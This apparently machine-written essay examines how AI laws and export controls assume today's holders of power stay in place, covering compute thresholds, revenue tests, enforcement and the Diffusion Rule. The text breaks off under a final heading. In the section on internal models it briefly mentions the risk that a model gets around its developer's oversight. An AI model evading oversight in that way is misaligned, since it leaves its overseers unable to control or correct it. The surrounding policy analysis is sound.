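# The assumption of stable power in the design of AI governance

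## What it means for AI rules to assume stable power

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and organisations through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union introduced its AI Act as a bill in 2021 and revised it at the last minute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-2025, legislators in the US states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). Such rules assign duties. For example, a company has to report something, an agency has to check the report, and a legislature or a group of states has to revise the rule when it goes out of date. Drafters give these duties to parties that can carry them out at the time of writing, usually ones that already hold power.

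A rule makes the stability assumption when it depends on today's holders of power keeping roughly their present shares. Drafters seldom state this assumption. Suppose a law binds the three companies that can currently build some product, and a fourth company then overtakes them from abroad. The law may stay in force for decades without covering the product that worried its drafters. The assumption does little harm where power shifts slowly. AI is a harder case because many who write about it expect the technology itself to change who holds power, and they disagree about who will gain.

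### Compute, frontier developers and AGI

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output through a vast number of additions and multiplications. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal numbers, or weights, by trial and error on large quantities of data. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training or, more loosely, the chips and data centres that supply it. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, although, as Hadfield stresses, researchers do not know why and cannot predict which capabilities will appear. Lawmakers therefore use compute as a stand-in for capability. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

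Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several laws define the group by compute and revenue. These companies hold most of the knowledge about how frontier models work and protect it through trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, which Hadfield contrasts with older industries. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but neither regulators nor universities can rebuild a frontier model to see how it behaves, so governments depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

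AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically useful cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to such definitions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that once a machine does a task, the task loses economic value and people move to others, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. The dispute matters in practice because a rule that takes effect "at AGI" needs somebody with the authority to declare that AGI has been reached.

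In late 2026 no system meets the stricter definition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the most capable closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Control of the hardware is more concentrated. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

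### Power and the levels at which it moves

Power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same wording, which they take from the sociologist Max Weber. He described power as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. On this definition, money, chips and votes are sources of power, but whether they give an actor power depends on who resists. For example, a company with four-fifths of a market has little power over a government whose every order it must obey.

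Laws and constitutions assign de jure power, while de facto power comes from wealth, organisation, force or being needed, regardless of the law. The two can diverge even if no law changes. For example, a parliament may still have the legal right to ban an AI model after hospitals and tax offices have come to depend on it, but the company that supplies the model then has strong bargaining power over any ban.

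The distribution of power is who holds power and how much each holds. Writers classify the holders in different ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) maps power among people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It counts these systems as a fourth kind of actor because of what they do, without attributing consciousness or personhood to them. For most existing rules, the more immediate question is which people and organisations control the systems, since those are the parties a court or a treaty can bind. The power of these people and organisations shifts at three levels.

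Besides the familiar contest between the United States and China, there is a gap between rich and poor countries. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) cites a United Nations advisory body's finding that seven countries were party to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, and more than a hundred were party to none.

*The AI power paradox* (2023), which Mustafa Suleyman co-wrote while he ran the AI company Inflection, suggests that the most important divide may be between companies and governments. The machine learning methods behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, yet by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that a Stanford index tracks. The essay questions the assumption of stable power by pointing out that talk of a race between Washington and Beijing presupposes that states can keep control of AI. It accepts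 that China might do so, because it has integrated its technology firms into the state, but doubts that Western governments can. Some events since then count against this forecast, as the US government has intervened by restricting chip exports and designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The third level is between elites and citizens. Stead and Hobbs list what has given ordinary people a stake in the structures they live under: employers need their labour, sellers need their custom, armies need soldiers, and governments need people's cooperation to carry out orders. Rulers have also depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them. If AI systems did enough of this work, a ruler or an executive would need to bargain with these groups much less. Elections and rights might remain in the constitution but lose the de facto power behind them.

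Power can shift differently at different levels. A government that directs money and electricity to its leading AI companies to outpace a rival state may succeed, but then find those companies harder to regulate at home. A rule that can withstand a change at one level may therefore still be vulnerable to a change at another.

### Persistence, entrenchment and redistribution

Three possible futures recur throughout this subject. Under persistence, the same holders keep the same shares of power. Under entrenchment, today's leading holders stay on top and gain a larger share. Under redistribution, who holds power changes, whether or not power also becomes more concentrated.

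People often treat the last two as the same thing and call both "concentration", and a small calculation shows why that is a problem. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each holder's share. If three actors, A, B and C, have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same value, here about 2.6. The last column of the table shows turnover, measured here as the percentage points of share that pass from one actor to another.

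| Future | Shares of A, B and C | Index | Equal-sized holders | Points that change hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Entrenchment | 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.665 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Redistribution | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Redistribution with concentration | 5 / 15 / 80 | 0.665 | 1.5 | 60 |

In the third row, A has fallen from first place to last, but the index has not changed. An authority that tracked only concentration would report no change, while any rule built around A's leadership would have serious problems. Turnover alone is also misleading, because thirty points change hands in both the second and third rows, yet the results are very different.

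Competition authorities quote the index on a scale that runs to 10,000, so 0.38 becomes 3,800, and US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts usage of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal providers, and the machines that print leading-edge chips at 10,000, which means a single supplier. Models need compute and compute needs chips, so nine evenly matched model companies have limited power against a supplier that all of them need and none can replace. Losing the supply altogether is a greater danger to them than paying a higher price for it. Market share is therefore only a rough guide to power, and the choice of which market to measure matters a good deal.

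Whether power looks stable also depends on which companies one counts as separate holders of it. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* says that the main players in AI barely changed in two years, and lists OpenAI as backed by Microsoft and Anthropic as backed by Amazon and Google. Power looks entrenched if OpenAI and Anthropic are grouped with their backers, but it looks more like it has been redistributed if they are treated as independent newcomers that became leading AI companies in a few years.

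One future can also lead into another. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. If the leader at that moment were a newcomer, power would be redistributed and then entrenched, and a rule might have to survive both changes.

### A test for any rule

To test whether a rule assumes stable power, an analyst can identify the actor that the rule relies on for compliance, enforcement or amendment. The analyst can then ask whether the rule would still work if that actor lost power, or if it gained power.

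For example, a law might require any company that trains a model above a compute threshold to send its safety results to a ministry. The law might also allow the ministry to fine companies that don't, and allow parliament to change the threshold.

A law might regulate an AI company because its training runs exceed a set threshold, and fine the company if it doesn't comply. The company could later lose power if a rival discovers a cheaper training method and builds a better model below the threshold. The law would then still bind the former leader but not the new one. Or the company could gain so much power that it could easily pay the fine and credibly threaten to withdraw its services.

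The ministry has to enforce the rule, but it starts from a weak position because its evidence comes from the firms it supervises. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (early 2024), Myers West asked whether any single nation could still muster enough "regulatory friction" to restrain large technology firms. The opposite case, in which the ministry grows much stronger, gets less attention. It could then use the reporting duty to favour a friendly company or take effective control of an unfriendly one, and a rule meant to check private power would serve the executive.

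Parliament has to amend the threshold, and a legislature can lose de facto power by failing to act. If only the legislature can change a threshold, deadlock leaves it fixed in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want AI policy to go through ordinary lawmaking, concede in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that decades of accumulating veto points have weakened American state capacity, and that this makes unilateral action by the executive look tempting.

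The answers are a matter of degree. Every rule relies on somebody, but a measure for the next two years can rely more heavily on those who hold power now than a treaty with no end date can. The worst case is an actor gaining power under a rule that can't be changed without its consent, because the actor best placed to fix the rule then has the least reason to. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar, would expect most rules to fail at enforcement, because he argues that AI is producing a condition of "a-legality", in which conventional legal and political institutions cannot restrain its potential for harm. His argument rests on legal theory, and it limits what the test can do, since comparing how dependent different rules are would have little point if no institution could hold AI power to account.

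### Four positions on what will happen

Some people expect institutions to adapt as they have before. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this in their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because societies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, such as electricity. They predict that there will be time to adjust, but they don't promise that the distribution of power will stay the same, and they list concentration of power among AI's risks.

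The AI Now Institute holds that AI, as companies now build it, entrenches existing imbalances of power and benefits today's largest technology firms. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), expects AI to overturn present institutions, because liberal democracy depends on a technological balance that AI is almost certain to change. Both forecasts could be right, since large firms could tighten their hold on the industry while governments weakened relative to everyone else.

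The remaining position concerns design. Forethought argues that an international AGI project has to build on the current distribution of power because only the countries that now hold power can adopt it. Its proposal therefore gives the United States 52% of the votes. One can accept this argument under any of the three forecasts. It is strongest when the agreement is signed, and it weakens once the vote shares that made the design acceptable no longer match the countries' actual power.

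A leading AI company can lose its position quickly. *The AI power paradox* recommended that AI companies join international summits and sign agreements alongside states, because they held the real power over the technology. In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven leading developers that made voluntary safety pledges. Within a year, its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had left to run Microsoft's AI division, and in 2025 the AI Now Institute left Inflection off its list of key players.

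## What laws on frontier developers presume about companies

Inflection's quick decline shows why a law on leading AI companies has to identify them without naming them, since a list of names could be out of date within a year or two. Four laws now use numerical thresholds instead. The EU AI Act uses training compute, while California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine compute with annual revenue. A threshold can cover a new leader automatically, but only if that company resembles the earlier leaders in what the threshold measures.

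### Who the four laws cover

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The second is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to designate the model because it has equivalent capabilities or impact, however much compute it used.

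This presumption is explicit, and a company can contest it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model qualifies, and it can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require that argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

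The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The power to fine took effect in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had delayed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The figure of 10²⁵ also stayed the same.

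The three American laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

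The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers and adds compulsory registration with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses them and adds a yearly independent audit. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

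| Law | Who carries the main duties | Who enforces | Largest fine | Who can change the number, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | The Commission; Parliament and Council then have three to six months to object |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m in revenue | Attorney General | $1m per violation | The legislature, with yearly official advice from January 2027 |
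| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Attorney General; the new office handles registration | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2029 |

### A worked example of the compute threshold

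Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters, or weights, by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

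6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the EU's threshold, which a model of this size would cross at about 16.7 trillion tokens. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, a developer would need about 167 trillion tokens, although in practice it would probably build a larger model.

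A developer can easily stop at 16 trillion tokens instead of 17, and the resulting model would be almost as capable. The more important weakness appears over time. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's models with a third of the compute next year and a ninth the year after. The table shows this effect for a level of capability that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today.

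| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Above the states' line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A model that California's lawmakers would regard as a frontier model today could therefore fall outside all three state laws within a year, and outside the EU's presumption within about two. The tripling is a rough average, so the real dates could be earlier or later. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, a model three years behind the leaders may be harmless. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the model is just as dangerous as before and the law no longer covers its developer.

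Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. A training run takes as many operations as before, but more companies can afford one above the threshold. The same Epoch estimates show that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so a developer that trains at 10²⁵ operations now and keeps pace would use around 2 × 10²⁶ in two years. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk, that this might change, and that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

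A fixed compute threshold thus covers more and more ordinary models while missing efficient ones. The EU's lower threshold works better under a redistribution of power, because it would cover a newcomer that trained at a tenth of the American threshold. But it also gives the AI Office a growing caseload, much of it from models that are no longer near the frontier.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. As chips became cheaper, a training run of the same size could have dropped below the cost threshold and out of the law's scope. The final version avoids this problem by following California's definitions.

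The state definitions also depend on who does the training. The operation count includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁴. The company would have a frontier model, but it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. A court might read the definition differently, but if this reading is right, the laws presume that power stays with those who pay for the largest training runs, even though others gain some of it through open-weight models.

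### Capable developers with little revenue

The $500 million threshold identifies powerful companies by the revenue they have already earned. California's legislature explained part of its reasoning in the law's findings. It wanted to cover the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So the legislature knew that the pattern could change and chose to deal with the change later. The assumption that high revenue will continue to accompany high capability is an inference from the definition, which does not state it.

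Suppose investors give a new company $3 billion, and it spends two years training models without selling anything. Once it starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations, it is a frontier developer under all three state laws. When it releases the model, it has to publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's languages, outputs, intended uses and restrictions. It also has to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or publish any assessment of catastrophic risk.

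Even the duties that apply to a small frontier developer are only weakly enforceable. In both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the fines for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to *large* frontier developers. California's whistleblower protections still cover a small company's safety staff, who can sue if it retaliates against them. But the Attorney General could not use the fine provisions against the company for failing to report an incident.

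The revenue test is also based on the previous year. If the company launched a product in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. The engrossed Illinois bill would then give it another 90 days before the audit duty begins. Under the rule on affiliates, a small laboratory controlled by a large company takes on that company's revenue. The revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count, even if it has invested billions.

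The AI Act has no revenue threshold. It would treat the same company as a provider of a model with systemic risk once it trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and the company could be fined up to €15 million even if it had no turnover.

### Models that never leave the building

A developer might keep its best model for its own use, for example to trade on financial markets or design the next model. The state laws require a transparency report when a developer *deploys* a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A purely internal model needs no such report, so the public might not know that it exists.

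The legislatures foresaw part of this. Large frontier developers must cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state, whereas New York's office must agree to the change. These summaries are exempt from public records laws in all three states, so officials may learn that a company is gaining power through a private model without legislators or competitors finding out.

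The two gaps are worse together. A developer with little revenue and a model it uses only internally owes neither a transparency report nor a summary to the state. It would have to report an incident, but since the main fines don't apply to it, the state relies heavily on its goodwill or on a whistleblower. A company that found a way to profit from its model without selling access would usually pass $500 million in revenue eventually, though perhaps after the months when its lead mattered most.

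The law in Europe is less clear. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a provider places on the EU market, so they would be hard to apply to a company outside the EU that used a model only in its own offices.

### Developers that belong to a state

New York and Illinois define a "person" with a list of private forms, such as firms, partnerships and corporations, that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". This definition plainly excludes a laboratory inside a government ministry. A state-owned corporation is a harder case, because corporations are on the list but the word "other" suggests that everything on it is nongovernmental. A court would have to decide. SB 53 has no definition of its own for "person".

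All three laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk. California's also does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the federal government took over a leading laboratory, or bought most of its output on suitable terms, much of the state oversight could lapse without anyone repealing it. The definitions in the New York and Illinois laws presume that frontier developers are private organisations, while in California's law that presumption is an inference from these exceptions and from a revenue test that makes little sense for a government programme. States have good constitutional reasons to avoid regulating the federal government, so this isn't necessarily a drafting mistake, but it means the laws cover only one of the ways control of AI could move.

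### If the regulated company grows stronger

An entrenched company will stay above the laws' thresholds, but the penalties may stop affecting what it does. California's largest single penalty, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. Penalties for several violations can add up, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine. A fine of 3% of revenue, as in the EU, would be $1.5 billion for the larger company.

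A percentage fine also depends on stable power, because the Commission must be willing to impose it. The Centre for Future Generations points out that most frontier AI comes from outside Europe and that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic. Such threats carry more weight as Europe relies more on the models.

State enforcement also relies on rules that the company itself writes. A large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a fine, but it can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws of this kind, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This approach handles technical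 change well because companies can update their frameworks without waiting for lawmakers, but it handles a change in power less well. If competition stopped disciplining the leading company, the company could lower its standards, explain why, and still comply with the law.

Illinois does the most to reduce this reliance on the company. Its auditor must see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including the source code.

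New York will fund the office that supervises large frontier developers by dividing its costs among them. With ten developers, none would be essential to the budget. If nine dropped out, the remaining one would pay for the entire office. The law would require it to keep paying, but the office would still be in the awkward position of supervising its only funder.

### How much change the laws could absorb

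All four laws include provisions for change, and the AI Act has the fastest formal procedure. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without new legislation. It first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. By Epoch's estimates, the largest training runs roughly double every six months, so the Commission could keep up fairly well by reviewing the threshold every year.

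The Commission has so far not changed the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* summarised an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and the threshold dated from 2023. One reason for caution is that companies plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

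The power to change the threshold could also end. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. After a revocation, the existing threshold would remain until the EU amended the Act, which took more than three years to pass.

The Commission's power to designate individual models is probably more useful against a sudden redistribution. The Commission could designate a newcomer's model at 5 × 10²⁴ operations without changing the threshold for anyone else. To do so, it would need to learn about the model in time from its own staff, the scientific panel or a provider that recognised and reported its model's capabilities. It would also need to be willing to act against a company that governments might be courting.

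The AI Act requires periodic reviews, but a company could rise or collapse several times between them. Article 112 requires a yearly assessment, but only of the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The first assessment appeared on 22 May 2026 and concluded that the high-risk list needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources by August 2028, and must review the whole Act by August 2029.

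Only the legislatures can change the compute and revenue thresholds in the three states. New York's office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and add reporting requirements, but that power doesn't mention the definitions, so the office probably can't change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The last definition is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers. Resources include more than revenue, so the department could also recommend counting investment or chip ownership. But it must favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, which is a reason to keep to a single public number.

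State legislation can be fairly quick. SB 53 reached California's legislature on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September. New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text before the law took effect. But if a recommendation arrived in January 2027, passed that autumn and took effect in January 2028, algorithms would, on Epoch's estimates, have become three times more efficient over that year. The three states use the same numbers, so their laws would all miss the same developer, although a correction in one state could also spread to the others.

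Some less prominent provisions track changes in ownership. Every large frontier developer in New York must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes. Privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%, so an investor could gain considerable influence without appearing on the form. The state has also started to build the capacity to use this information, with a dedicated AI enforcement unit that the Attorney General announced in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

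These mechanisms could probably handle a gradual increase in compute, or one well-funded private company replacing another as leader. They would work much less well if the leading developer had little revenue, trained its models cheaply or belonged to a government. They also offer little protection against a company that has become so important that lawmakers hesitate to use their powers.

### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

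Many critics object that such laws strengthen the large firms they regulate. Compliance has fixed costs. If a framework, its assessments and an audit cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.02% at one earning $50 billion. SB 53 also turns existing practice into a legal duty. According to its findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Those companies had therefore already paid for much of what the law requires, while a later entrant would have to build it from nothing. This advantage to incumbents is an inference from the law's findings.

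The best evidence on the general point comes from the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and companies belonging to Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

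The GDPR shows that a rule can quickly raise market concentration even when nobody intends it, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. It applies to businesses of almost any size, while the American AI laws exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from their most expensive duties. A newcomer can therefore train a frontier model, sell it and grow for some time before it needs a framework or an auditor, which is a strong reply to the charge that these laws raise concentration. A similar effect could still appear in AI. Small suppliers lost out under the GDPR partly because their customers found it safer to deal with fewer companies. If banks or hospitals came to insist on suppliers with published frameworks and clean audits, small AI developers would have to comply voluntarily or lose the business.

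The exemption that protects newcomers also lets a capable newcomer escape oversight. Lowering the revenue threshold would cover more unusual developers but also impose more costs on the companies most likely to challenge the incumbents. To soften this trade-off, lawmakers could, for example, require incident reports and risk assessments from every frontier developer, backed by fines, and require audits only from those with high revenue.

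The reply is weaker in Europe. Article 99 of the AI Act lowers many of the Act's fines for small companies, but the separate article on fines for general-purpose models does not. A start-up with €20 million in turnover and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could in principle be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Few small companies could train such a model when 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros, but more will be able to as chips get cheaper.

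Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to count how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are small. The first count is due by August 2028. It covers every kind of AI business under the Act, from makers of recruitment software to frontier developers, so the total could be high even if none of the new companies were frontier developers.

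## What export controls and federal orders presume about governments

EU and state laws regulate companies that already have the chips to train a frontier model. The US federal government has tried to control who can get those chips and, since June 2026, who can use the finished models. Its main tool is export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. These measures depend on the United States and its allies keeping control of advanced chips, and on the executive branch (the president and the federal departments) being able and willing to oversee AI.

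### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The most ambitious of these controls was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. Earlier rules had restricted chip sales to China and some other countries, but this one covered most of the world and sorted countries into three groups. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments.

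| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No limit | Companies based here could hold them under strict security standards |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Israel, Poland | Small orders free, larger ones subject to caps | Companies based here would generally not get them |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Licences refused by default | Banned |

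The caps applied to total processing power, which analysts usually convert into equivalents of the H100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip. Brazil, for example, was in the middle group. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Brazilian university could buy up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, and they would not count towards any national cap. A company that wanted 20,000 would need a licence, and its chips would count towards Brazil's cap of about 50,000 through 2027. That would leave 30,000, too few for a second company that wanted 40,000. Brazil could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States that aligned its export controls and technology security with American ones.

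A Brazilian company could also apply for "validated" status, which came with its own chip allocation. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this allocation would rise in stages to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. In return, the company had to meet strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China.

American cloud companies had an easier route. With validated status, they could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, as long as they kept at least half of it in the United States and three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore install 140,000 in Brazil, nearly three times Brazil's own allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence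 Diffusion* (2025) confirms that those chips would not count against the national cap. Renting from an American company would have been the simplest way for many Brazilian businesses to get a lot of computing power.

The rule also created the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the state laws also use, including models that foreigners had trained on US-controlled chips. It did not cover open-weight models. CSIS noted that this gave countries in the middle group a reason to favour open models, many of which come from China.

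### What the rule needed in order to work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and CSIS thought the rule was meant to keep the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

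The rule depended on American leadership, even if officials could describe that leadership as a goal rather than an assumption, because a cap on American chips only constrains a buyer who can't get equally good ones elsewhere. CSIS thought the policy would hold only while complying cost less than switching suppliers, other suppliers' chips remained too inefficient to be a real alternative, and China's AI industry grew more slowly than Washington expected. If those conditions failed, the caps would mostly restrict American sellers.

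The caps would also have tightened without anyone changing them. Because the rule counted processing power, an allocation of 50,000 H100s came to about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,000 of the GB300 after that. The country's total computing power would be the same in each case. But if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed stock of computing power shrinks relative to those runs, to between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of its original size in two years. The bureau could easily have raised the caps, and it deliberately set none beyond 2027 because technology and geopolitics were changing. But only the United States could amend the rule, so countries in the middle group had to rely on American goodwill.

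Some critics doubted the American lead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the bureau that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed American leadership was "far from assured". It argued that American companies needed users worldwide because users generate data for improving models. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that the attempt to create a two-tiered world order would fail and might produce the opposite of what its designers intended.

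### Why Washington dropped the rule, and what followed

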